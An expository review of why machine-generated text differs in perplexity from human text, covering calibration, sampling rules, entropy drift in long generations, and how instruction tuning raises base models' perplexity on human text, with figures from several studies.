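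Pretraining should work against such a gap because it minimises log loss, and the sharper model's overconfidence makes its log loss higher than necessary. Raising its temperature to about 1.7 would cut the log loss from 1.88 to 1.76 bits, and the text it produced at that temperature would also average 1.76 bits. The two values are always equal at the temperature that minimises log loss, because the slope of log loss with respect to temperature is zero there only if they are equal.

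For a real model, this argument covers only single next tokens that follow human text. A model that writes a whole page continues its own earlier words, so small errors could build up. We therefore have to measure whether base models are calibrated over long texts.

### Why can other models predict the text too?

Detectors usually score a text with a different model from the one that wrote it. If $q$ generates the text and $r$ scores it, the gap becomes

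$$L(p,r) - L(q,r) = \big[H(p) - H(q)\big] + \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, r)\big]$$

The first bracket is the same for every scorer, so low entropy in the generator lowers the perplexity of its text under any scorer, although a large enough mismatch between the two models can cancel this effect. Under the perfect model in the table, text from the sharper model averages 1.45 bits, against 1.75 for human text. The machine text scores lower even though the scorer fits human writing exactly, because the generator overuses a word that is also common in human writing. Text from the flatter model would average 1.9 bits under the same scorer.

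The second bracket favours machine text when the scorer is closer to the generator than to human writers. This would happen if two models trained on much the same web pages shared some of their mistakes, as they probably do. The effect is largest when a model scores its own text, which may be why GPT-2 XL's text stood out from human text far more under GPT-2 XL than under LLaMA 7B in the benchmark by Dugan and colleagues.

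Mudireddy and colleagues suggest in an early version of their paper that the typical sets of two different models probably do not overlap at all, since each is a vanishingly small share of all possible texts. With 100 tokens to choose from and an entropy of 3.5 bits per token, a model's typical texts of $n$ tokens make up at most about one in $2^{3.1n}$ of all texts of that length. But small sets can still overlap if the two models are similar. A text can also lie outside the scorer's typical set because it is too predictable, as the sharper model's text does at 1.45 bits under a scorer whose own entropy is 1.75 bits.

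Some of the predictability of machine text can be measured without a neural scorer. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) compares how well human and machine texts of similar length compress. The machine texts compressed better, and they became more compressible with length, while the human texts did not. The M4 samples gave the opposite result, so the difference probably depends on the generator and the type of writing.

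*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares four-word sequences in machine and human text. After the same three words, a simple model built from machine text has fewer possible fourth words than one built from human text. The phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the study's larger machine-written corpus and 870 times in the human one. Any model trained on English would give such a stock phrase a high probability, but typicality does not explain why a generator would use it three times as often as people do. A calibrated model that had learned the phrase's frequency would use it about as often as people.

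### Do people avoid the obvious?

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the opening paragraphs of web pages and compared the results with the real continuations. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38. Beam search, which keeps a small number of the most probable partial texts at each step, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48. The human text rarely stayed highly probable for long and repeatedly used less likely, more informative words.

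Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is an intrinsic property of human language. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims of conversation include being as informative as the situation requires. If people avoid stating the obvious, they will avoid texts in which every word is as predictable as possible. They also argue that a model trained to predict one word at a time will struggle to learn this tendency, and that making the model larger is unlikely to help.

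The paper does not test the conjecture, and much of the observation can be explained without a communicative motive. Repeated flips of a biased coin involve no communication, yet they also almost never produce the most likely sequence. Beam search looks for the most likely text, so its output should have lower perplexity than nearly any ordinary sample, whether written by a human or a model.

A model could presumably also learn the habit of leaving out the obvious word. If people tend to omit it, it appears less often in the training text, and the model should give it a lower probability. Predicting one word at a time doesn't prevent this in principle, because the chain rule of probability can express any distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word probabilities. Grice's maxims would make plain samples more predictable than human text only if models failed to learn the maxims'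 effects in practice. In Holtzman and colleagues' own data, plain samples from GPT-2 were harder to predict than human text, so the very low perplexities came from how the program chose the tokens.

### Uniform information density

A related theory in psycholinguistics, the uniform information density hypothesis, holds that speakers choosing between phrasings of the same message prefer those that spread surprisal more evenly across the sentence. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell illustrate it with the question "How big is the family (that) you cook for?" Without the optional "that", the word "you" both signals the start of a relative clause and supplies part of its content. Including "that" puts these two pieces of information on separate words.

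The usual explanation for why people include optional words such as "that" is that the effort of processing a word grows faster than its surprisal, as *Thesis proposal* (2024) sets out. Suppose "you" has a surprisal of 6 bits on its own, but with "that" before it, "that" has 4 bits and "you" has 2. If effort is the square of surprisal, including "that" reduces the total effort from 36 to 20. It also lowers the average surprisal from 6 bits per word to 3, so the preference for optional words can make human text more predictable per token.

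Evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Thesis proposal* reports that a measure with this faster-than-linear growth in effort correlated somewhat better with people's ratings of sentence acceptability. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (2021) tested both reading times and acceptability ratings, and found clearer support in the ratings. Results also depend on how researchers define evenness. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) stresses that the hypothesis concerns a choice between two otherwise identical utterances, so researchers must turn it into a measurable prediction before testing it on a collection of texts.

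A more basic problem with using the hypothesis to explain the perplexity gap is that it concerns how evenly surprisal is spread, while perplexity depends on average surprisal. A text in which every token has 1 bit of surprisal is as uniform as one in which every token has 6, but their perplexities are 2 and 64. The 2021 study offers a possible link, since it found the strongest trend towards the average surprisal of the whole language, rather than that of the sentence or document. If people are drawn to that average, text far below it should sound unnatural.

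Meister, Vieira and Cotterell argue that beam search works well in translation because it favours text with even surprisal. They proved that beam search is equivalent to an exact search that penalises any step whose surprisal exceeds the lowest one available. In their experiments, translations with less variable surprisal also scored higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. But beam search keeps surprisal even by keeping it low at every step. In the open-ended writing that Holtzman and colleagues studied, human text had much more variable token probabilities than beam search's repetitive output.

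*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) contrasts uniform density, where a writer spreads information evenly, with maximum density, where a writer always picks the shorter alternative. It suggests that base models learn the human pattern of uniform density from their training text, while post-training for tasks such as mathematics and code may favour denser constructions. If post-training leads models to drop words like the optional "that", it would raise the average surprisal per token, and therefore perplexity.

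### The probability-quality paradox

People's ratings of a text rise with the probability a model assigns it, up to a point, and then fall. Meister, Wiher and colleagues explain this with the expected information hypothesis, under which text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language. Text is hard to follow when its surprisal is far above that level and dull when it is far below.

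They tested the hypothesis on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, each further trained on its task. They generated texts with a range of sampling and search methods, and five people rated each of 200 examples per method and task. To estimate the model's entropy for each prompt, they averaged the surprisal of 100 plain samples. The surprisal of the human stories and the best-rated machine stories clustered around this entropy, while that of the worst-rated ones was often far below it. The good texts also fell within one standard deviation of the entropy more often than plain samples did.

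That last comparison is the strongest evidence, because the human texts' average alone would show only that the model was roughly calibrated. The test still cannot separate the effect of low surprisal from the effects of faults that tend to accompany it. Greedy and beam search often produce repetitive text, and raters may have disliked the repetition rather than the low surprisal.

The hypothesis is also about the entropy of human language, but the test must use a model's entropy. The two differ for the sharper model in the table, whose entropy is 1.33 bits, while human text scores 1.88 bits. Text close to that model's entropy would be much more predictable than human writing.

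In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) apply the same idea to each word. They propose that every word in natural-sounding text has a surprisal close to the entropy of the distribution over possible next words at that point. In human text for three tasks, the difference between the two was centred near zero.

A centre near zero is weak support for this, since the average difference is zero for any model that is calibrated on human contexts. A text can be typical as a whole even if none of its individual words are. For example, each toss of the coin has a surprisal of either 0.15 or 3.32 bits, so no toss is within 0.3 bits of the entropy of 0.47, but the average over a long run is almost exactly that.

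Their sampling rule works as follows:

1. Calculate the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Rank the tokens by how close their surprisal is to that entropy.
3. Keep the closest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\tau$.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw a token.

Unlike top-k and top-p, this rule can exclude the most likely token. In the four-word language, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the first two words have surprisals of 1 and 2 bits. With $\tau = 0.2$, the rule keeps only the second word, and the text averages 2 bits per word, above the 1.75 of human text. With $\tau = 0.7$, it keeps the first two words, and the average falls to 1.33. The rule can therefore make text harder or easier to predict than human writing.

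Meister, Pimentel and colleagues tested the rule on stories by a version of GPT-2 Large trained on the task. With $\tau = 0.2$, its stories had a perplexity of 14.25 on one of the paper's two measures, against 16.33 for human stories. They also had the highest average rating, 4.15, but the ratings barely differed. Human stories got 4.12, and every sampling rule scored between 4.09 and 4.15, with standard errors of 0.02. Top-k sampling with $k = 30$ produced stories with a perplexity of 7.07, less than half the human figure, and raters still gave them 4.13, so they do not seem to have minded the extra predictability. The $\tau = 0.2$ setting did worst on Mauve, a measure of how closely a collection of machine texts resembles human ones, with 0.78 against 0.96 for $\tau = 0.95$.

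## Is text from a base model as predictable as human text?

How predictable a base model's text is depends on how its tokens are sampled. Text sampled without truncation or a lowered temperature has a higher average perplexity than human text, and the gap grows as the text gets longer. With the truncation or lower temperatures that people commonly use, the model's text is about as predictable as human text, or more so.

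### One model, a wide range of perplexities

Holtzman and colleagues tested many sampling rules besides beam search on continuations of web pages. They gave GPT-2 Large, which had no instruction or preference tuning, up to 40 tokens of each page, and it generated up to 200 more, for 5,000 passages. They then used the model's original probabilities to score both its text and the human text. The last column shows the share of texts that ended by repeating a phrase at least three times.

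| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |

Machine text can be less or more predictable than human text depending only on the sampling rule. Plain samples averaged 0.88 bits per token more than human text, while top-k samples with k = 40 averaged 0.85 bits less. This 1.7-bit difference between the two rules is larger than the 1.1-bit difference between human text and text from Mistral's chat model, measured with LLaMA 7B, in the benchmark by Dugan and colleagues.

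Top-p sampling came closest to the perplexity of human text, but this was partly by design. Holtzman and colleagues argued that a good sampling rule should produce text with about the same perplexity as human text, and they tried many settings of each rule. A smaller p would have given a lower perplexity than human text.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" attributes the high perplexity of text sampled without truncation to the model giving too much total probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. When one of these tokens is drawn, it becomes part of the context for everything that follows. In one of the paper's examples, a news story by GPT-2 about stranded whales mentions a migration of "umidauda", a word the model made up.

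A newer base model shows the same pattern. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts from Dugan and colleagues' benchmark. Human text had a perplexity of 14.32, and plain samples from the model had 38.08. Perplexity fell to 11.07 at a temperature of 0.9 and to 4.10 at 0.7. Top-p sampling gave 19.07 with p = 0.95 and 10.41 with p = 0.9. So for both GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-3B, the temperature that matches human perplexity lies between 0.9 and 1.

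The exact values for Llama are less reliable than the pattern. Top-k sampling gave a perplexity of 16.04 with k = 50 but 9.63 with k = 75, even though a larger k allows less likely tokens. With k = 1,000 it gave 73.69, nearly twice the 38.08 for plain sampling. A few extremely improbable texts probably dominate some of these averages, and they may also have inflated the figure for plain sampling.

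Dubois and colleagues also measured the effect of a repetition penalty, which Dugan and colleagues had applied to half of the base-model texts in their benchmark. Even a mild penalty of 1.05 raised perplexity from 38.08 to 107.55. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the very high perplexity of MPT's text in that benchmark.

### Why does predictability drift?

We might expect a model that predicts human text well to produce text with about the same average surprisal. Braverman, Chen and colleagues tested this on four models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). They started each model from a passage of real text, sampled more than 500 continuations without altering the probabilities, and measured the entropy of the 700th token. The table gives the exponential of that entropy, which can be compared with perplexity. LSTMs are an older kind of neural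 network than transformers, which nearly all current language models use.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity of human text | Exponential of entropy at token 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM with a convolutional input layer | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 was the best of the four at predicting human text but had the largest drift, 1.4 bits per token. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's data, so the human text used for GPT-2 came from *New York Times* articles. The paper plots entropy step by step for two models. In both, entropy started near the log loss and then rose quickly.

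Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a model's entropy can be from its log loss. Suppose the KL divergence between human text and the model is at most $\varepsilon$ per token, the text has $T$ tokens and the vocabulary has $M$. Then, with both quantities averaged per token,

$$|L(p,q) - H(q)| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that any bounded quantity has similar averages under two distributions that are close in KL divergence. The quantity here is the surprisal of a whole text. Mixing a tiny share of uniformly random text into the model keeps the surprisal bounded, because no text then has a probability of nearly zero. The KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step, so it grows with $T$, and so does the limit.

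This limit is too loose to guarantee anything for real models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, it guarantees a gap below 1 bit per token only if the KL divergence is below about three millionths of a bit per token. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches about $1/T$, the limit exceeds the largest entropy any model could have. The limit also applies in both directions, so it does not explain why entropy rises rather than falls.

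The paper shows why such a small error can matter so much with the example of a model that writes exactly like a person, except that at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. Its log loss on human text is only about 0.0014 bits per token higher than a perfect model's. But in a text of 1,000 tokens, it has a 63% chance of switching before the end, and on average over a third of the tokens are random. If normal text has 3.5 bits per token and random words have 15.6, the model's average entropy is about 8 bits per token. The fault barely raises log loss because human text never contains the random words that would trigger it.

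Real models seem to be roughly calibrated on human text. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) uses a model to estimate the temperature at which a text appears to have been written. Across a range of small and medium-sized models, the estimates for human text were all close to 1, with jokes at about 1.1 and code at about 0.9. A large excess of entropy must therefore arise mainly when a model continues its own text.

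### Do larger models drift less?

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in 19 base models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles (the WikiText dataset), short stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). Given 128 tokens of the human text, it wrote up to 1,024 tokens of its own. Using 5,000 examples from each dataset, the researchers compared the average entropy at each step with the average log loss on the human continuation at the same step.

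Log loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the human text went on, while the entropy of the models' own text rose. Entropy was well above log loss in all three datasets. The gap widened about as fast for large models as for small ones on articles and stories, but more slowly for larger models on code.

To explain this, Cao and colleagues used a deliberately simple model of how generation goes wrong. The model sees $m$ tokens in training and then writes by sampling from them. If it ever produces a token that it saw only once in training, it derails, and everything after that has higher entropy. If the chance of derailing is $q$ per step and derailed text has $C$ more bits of entropy per token, the average entropy at step $t$ is approximately

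$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

So entropy rises in a straight line as long as $qt$ is small. If each token has a 1 in 5,000 chance of derailing the text, and derailing adds 5 bits of entropy per token, average entropy would be almost 1 bit higher by token 1,000.

More training data should make rare tokens more familiar, but it also introduces new rare tokens. In natural language, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank: the $i$-th most common word has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. The expected chance of drawing a token that appeared exactly once in training is then proportional to

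$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

A thousand times more data cuts this chance to a tenth when $\alpha$ is 1.5, but by less than half when $\alpha$ is 1.1. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, new words seen only once offset nearly all the gain from seeing old words again.

Cao and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ for each dataset and used it to predict a scaling exponent, assuming that training data grows in proportion to model size. An exponent of −0.3 means that the gap between entropy and log loss is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.3, so a model ten times larger has half the gap.

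| Dataset | Estimated α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The overall average exponents are about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. With an exponent of −0.05, the gap is only 11% smaller for a model ten times larger. The gap shrinks noticeably faster with size in the newer families. Qwen2.5's largest model is 144 times the size of its smallest, and an exponent of −0.13 over that range would roughly halve the gap. Cao and colleagues suspect that this is because the newer families' developers use cleaner, less varied data late in pretraining, but most of the developers have not published enough detail to check.

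The rare-token argument correctly predicts that code improves faster than prose, but that is only one clear contrast, and three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. The formula also strictly requires $\alpha$ above 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary cannot add up to 1, but the estimate of $\alpha$ for Wikipedia is below 1. Real models also use context and rarely derail because of a single unusual word. Cao and colleagues suggest that the argument carries over if ideas and topics are as unevenly distributed as words, but they did not measure this.

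### Why averages can mislead

Individual plain samples can be easy to predict even when the average perplexity is high. Cao and colleagues ranked Wikipedia-style excerpts written by Qwen2.5-14B by average surprisal and printed some from the low, middle and high end. The low-surprisal excerpts were either repetitive or copied from training text. One, about an episode of *The Office*, had a perplexity of 1.07. Those in the middle had a perplexity of about 13 and read well. One excerpt at the high end had a perplexity of about 2,000 and was mostly broken code and stray symbols.

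This spread may help explain why Mitchell and colleagues found that plain samples from base models were usually more predictable than human text to the model that generated them. Their measure, AUC, depends only on which text in each pair is more predictable, so a few incoherent samples have little effect on it. Those samples can still raise the average perplexity of machine text above the human average, even if most machine texts have lower perplexity than most human ones.

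The choice of human text also matters. If a model fits that text badly, its own text looks predictable by comparison, which may be why perplexity detected GPT-2's text better than that of the much larger GPT-NeoX in Mitchell and colleagues' tests. If the model has memorised the human text, its own text looks less predictable by comparison. Wikipedia is common in training data, so memorisation probably lowers log loss on the Wikipedia articles and makes the gap there look larger. But memorisation wouldn't explain why the entropy of the model's own text rises from step to step.

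### What lowering the temperature does

Cao and colleagues repeated their measurements at lower temperatures, down to 0.8. Unlike Holtzman and colleagues, they used the altered probabilities to score the human text as well as to generate the model's text. Each reduction in temperature lowered entropy and raised log loss. Human text became harder to predict because a lower temperature takes probability away from the less likely words that people sometimes use.

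At some temperature below 1, the two quantities are equal, and the model's text is on average as predictable to it as human text. This temperature was similar for models of different sizes, as one would expect if they drift at similar rates. It would also explain why people use about the same amount of truncation on large models as on small ones. (Instruction tuning also generally lowered entropy and raised log loss.)

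Lowering the temperature raised the models' log loss on human text, which they predicted best at a temperature of about 1 or higher. If their next-token predictions had been too spread out on human text, a slightly lower temperature should have improved them. Yet the models needed a lower temperature to generate text as predictable as human text. Lowering the temperature thus offsets the drift in long texts by making each individual prediction too confident.

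The same measurement does not work for top-k or top-p sampling. These rules give many tokens a probability of zero, and a single such token in human text makes the log loss infinite. Studies of these rules therefore score text with the model's original probabilities, so the perplexity of human text does not depend on the sampling rule.

Braverman and colleagues proved that a model can in principle be calibrated without predicting human text any worse, by applying a temperature to the probabilities of whole texts rather than single tokens. This requires a sum over every possible text, so nobody can do it for a real model. They also tried a practical approximation that makes a token less likely if it would leave the model very uncertain about the next one. This reduced the perplexity of long generations from the Penn Treebank LSTM by almost 20 points.

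Cao and colleagues extended the idea to the expected entropy of the rest of the text. They proved that their method calibrates a model without raising its log loss, provided that another model can accurately predict that future entropy. The proof shows that such calibration is possible, but the method is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every step and every possible token. Even if it worked perfectly, it would make machine text only as predictable as human text.

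### Prompts, length and repetition

Most of these experiments started the model from human text, which helps to limit the drift. At the first step, the whole context is human, so a roughly calibrated model has about the right entropy. As the model's own words fill more of the context, its errors have more influence. A short excerpt after a long human prompt should therefore show little of the drift, even with plain sampling.

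Whether generated text becomes more or less predictable as it gets longer depends on the sampling rule. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, generated texts of 900 tokens with the smallest GPT-2. With a large k or p, average surprisal rose and the writing became incoherent. With a small k or p, surprisal fell and the writing became repetitive. At some settings in between, it levelled off, as it did for the one human text they used. They tested only one prompt, with ten samples for each setting, so the exact settings may not carry over to other prompts.

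Their examples are 200-token continuations of a passage about Claude Shannon and Alan Turing. The human continuation averaged 5.29 bits per token, a plain sample averaged 6.34, and two samples with p = 0.4 averaged 1.47 and 1.89. The 1.47-bit sample repeated nearly the same sentence about a German naval cipher until it reached the length limit.

Low temperatures can also make a base model start again when it should have stopped. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B wrote a research abstract at a temperature of 0.5, then repeated the prompt and began the same abstract again. The second copy is very easy to predict from the first, so a fixed length limit longer than the document's natural length can lower perplexity further.

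Repetition explains the lowest perplexities, but not why truncated sampling ordinarily lowers perplexity. Nearly three quarters of the texts GPT-2 Large produced with greedy decoding ended in loops. With top-k sampling (k = 40), fewer than 1% did, yet the top-k texts still had little more than half the perplexity of human text. Basu and colleagues found that the share of repeated words fell almost linearly as average surprisal rose, with little difference between sampling rules. Repetition of whole sentences largely disappeared above about 2.5 bits per token.

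Basu and colleagues used these findings to design a sampling rule, also called Mirostat, that lets the user set a target for the average surprisal. After each token, the rule compares that token's surprisal with the target and adjusts k to allow more or fewer unlikely tokens. On GPT-2, the average surprisal stayed close to the target for targets below about 5 bits, roughly the level of plain sampling.

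They then asked 43 people to rate texts averaging 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits per token. The texts at 3 bits got the best ratings for fluency, coherence and overall quality, and more than half of the raters thought a person had written them. Readers preferred text about 2 bits per token more predictable than GPT-2's plain samples, which is a reason to use truncation even with a base model.

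## Do instruction-tuned models predict human text better or worse than base models?

Instruction-tuned models usually predict human text worse than the base models they came from. Tuning typically raises perplexity by 30% to 50% on human text, including encyclopedia articles, web pages, stories and even chat data. The exceptions are mostly particular kinds of words rather than whole texts.

As Cao and colleagues found, instruction tuning generally raises log loss on human text. Other studies cover more kinds of text and newer models.

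### A test on nine collections of text

An early systematic comparison comes from Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared Llama 2 with two post-trained versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and compared the open model OLMo with its RLHF version. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text in four groups:

- typical pretraining text, from Wikipedia, scientific preprints and the web-page collection C4
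- text newer than the models, from BBC news and recent preprints
- instruction data, from a collection called Humpback
- chat data, from OpenAssistant and from Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" dialogues

The post-trained models had higher perplexity in all four groups. The result on chat data is the most surprising, because predicting conversations is close to what post-training is supposed to teach. (Not all of this text is human, since a language model wrote the assistant's side of Anthropic's dialogues.)

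A post-trained model might still contain the information it needs to predict ordinary text, but not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues trained both the base and the post-trained models further on each collection and measured perplexity again. The post-trained models still had higher perplexity, even on the instruction and chat data. If unfamiliar formatting had been the only problem, further training should have fixed it. The test doesn't show that the ability is permanently lost, because the post-trained models started with higher perplexity and longer training might have closed the gap.

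Alternatively, post-trained models may rank the possible next tokens as well as before but assign them the wrong probabilities. Changing the temperature, for example, changes the log loss but never the order of the tokens. Li and colleagues tested the ranking with the Shannon game, which counts how many wrong words a model ranks above the right one. They used LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which the model must predict the final word.

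| Model | Final words predicted exactly | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.64 |

At both sizes, the chat version needed more guesses than the base model, so post-training did more than rescale the probabilities. The 70B chat model got almost as many words exactly right as its base model but needed 40% more guesses on average. A few passages where the right word ranked very low could explain the higher average. The one-point difference in exact predictions means little, since the 7B base model scored higher than the much larger 70B one by nearly as much.

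### How large is the loss?

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) scored about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles with Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied how well Alibaba's Qwen3 models work when their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. The table uses its baseline results, which are for the unmodified models. The figures for the post-trained Qwen3 8B model come from a similar study, *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025). The first two rows of the table give perplexity per word, and the others per token.

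| Model | Human text | Base | Post-trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed documents | 9.86 | 13.91 | 41% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mixed documents | 9.80 | 12.76 | 30% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Wikipedia | 12.7 | 20.9 | 65% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Web pages | 17.1 | 25.4 | 49% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Wikipedia | 9.39 | 16.7 | 78% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Web pages | 13.4 | 19.2 | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | Wikipedia | 7.90 | 13.7 | 73% |
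| Qwen3 4B | Web pages | 11.6 | 16.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | Wikipedia | 6.99 | 9.73 | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | Web pages | 10.4 | 13.55 | 30% |

These losses are large compared with the gains from making a model bigger. On the mixed documents, Llama 2 13B needs 0.17 fewer bits per word than Llama 2 7B, while the chat version of the 7B model needs 0.50 more. The post-trained Qwen3 4B model predicts Wikipedia slightly worse than the 0.6B base model, despite having more than six times as many parameters. The loss looks smaller for the 8B model, but its base and post-trained figures come from separate studies, which may have prepared the text differently.

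Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found a wider range of increases in perplexity after instruction tuning. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Falcon on two collections of English text, the Dundee Corpus and Natural Stories. The instruction-tuned version had higher perplexity in all ten comparisons, with increases from 14% for Falcon 40B on Natural Stories to 101% for Llama 2 7B on the Dundee Corpus.

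*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families on dialogue. Each model continued a conversation as the human user, and the study compared the surprisal the model assigned to its own turns with the surprisal it assigned to the real human turns. The two were nearly equal for base models, but instruction-tuned models assigned much higher surprisal to the human turns than to their own. The base-model result fits the earlier finding that base models' text drifts little when it is short and follows a human context. The gap for instruction-tuned models doesn't show whether post-training changed the surprisal of the human turns, of the models' own turns, or both.

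### Predicting what people choose

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from 208,021 participants with almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for real words and another for made-up ones. The model reads the transcript and predicts each response.

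Post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 predicted the responses worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. The effects are small, but in the Qwen family they grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models meanwhile kept improving.

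Binz and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence alone explained the post-trained models' worse predictions. Overconfidence alone would not make a model's most likely answer match the human response less often. The match rate fell after post-training, so overconfidence can't be the only cause. This agrees with the Shannon game, where the ranking of predictions also got worse.

The largest losses were on reasoning and on experiments about language. The reasoning losses probably arise because people make systematic mistakes in reasoning tasks, while developers reward models for correct answers. But this wouldn't explain a loss on Wikipedia. The dataset also tests only the responses, which are often a single key press, so it is weaker evidence about the perplexity of ordinary prose.

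### Where post-training helps

Post-training can improve predictions for some words while making the average worse. Tjuatja and Neubig grouped words that occur in similar contexts and looked for groups that one of two models predicted clearly better. They found 26 such groups for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and the chat version did better on 17 of them, despite its much higher overall perplexity. The chat version was better at predicting several features of narrative style, web markup and certain grammatical constructions, while the base model was better at predicting source attributions and archival formatting. In the OLMo 2 pair, the post-trained model was better at predicting set phrases such as "have a word with".

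The 17 groups may contain few words, so they don't contradict the rise in perplexity. A model can also do better on most words and still have a worse average. For example, the sharper model in the four-word language gives the most common word too much probability. It predicts half of all words better than the perfect model does, but it predicts the others so much worse that its log loss is higher. An overconfident chat model could similarly predict set phrases better and everything less predictable worse.

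One instruction-tuned model did have lower perplexity on whole texts than a base model. In Kuribayashi and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained with SFT, had a perplexity of 72.95 on the Dundee Corpus and 38.23 on Natural Stories, compared with 79.65 and 44.79 for the base model davinci-002. But OpenAI released davinci-002 more than a year after text-davinci-002, so they may not be versions of the same model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, had perplexities of 84.17 and 44.38, slightly higher than davinci-002 on the Dundee Corpus and slightly lower on Natural Stories.

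Further training on human behaviour can also reverse the loss that Binz and colleagues found. They tested Centaur, a model trained on an earlier, smaller version of their dataset. It predicted responses in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. The effect of further training therefore depends on what that training rewards, and assistants' training does not reward predicting people.

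### Plausibility, metaphor and reading times

Post-training can raise a model's perplexity on two sentences without changing which is more probable, for example by halving the probability of both. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, tested how models rank sentences, using pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passes if it gives the more plausible sentence a higher probability.

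On this kind of pair, the hardest of three, accuracy fell after instruction tuning from 82% to 73% for Mistral and from 79% to 74% for Falcon, and stayed at 71% for MPT. People scored 95%. On the two easier kinds, all the models scored between 91% and 97%, and each model's base and instruction-tuned versions were within three points of each other.

Kauf and colleagues also tested whether models use context. "The girl had a little beak" is strange by itself but makes sense if she has dressed up as a canary for Halloween. The base models gave words like "beak" a higher probability after a sentence that made them plausible than after one that didn't in 97% to 99% of cases, and the instruction-tuned models did so in 90% to 96%. Post-training therefore seems to preserve most of a model's ability to judge plausibility. But choosing between two sentences is much easier than ranking every possible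 next word, which may be why the loss was clearer in the Shannon game.

Results on metaphors are more mixed. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, tested whether words used in new metaphors have higher surprisal than words used in familiar ones. They compared six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on four datasets. Instruction tuning strengthened the link between surprisal and novelty in 9 of the 24 comparisons and weakened it in 15. The gains were at most 0.04 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1, while the largest losses were about 0.14. Llama's instruction-tuned models did better than its base models on metaphors from real texts and mostly worse on metaphors invented for experiments.

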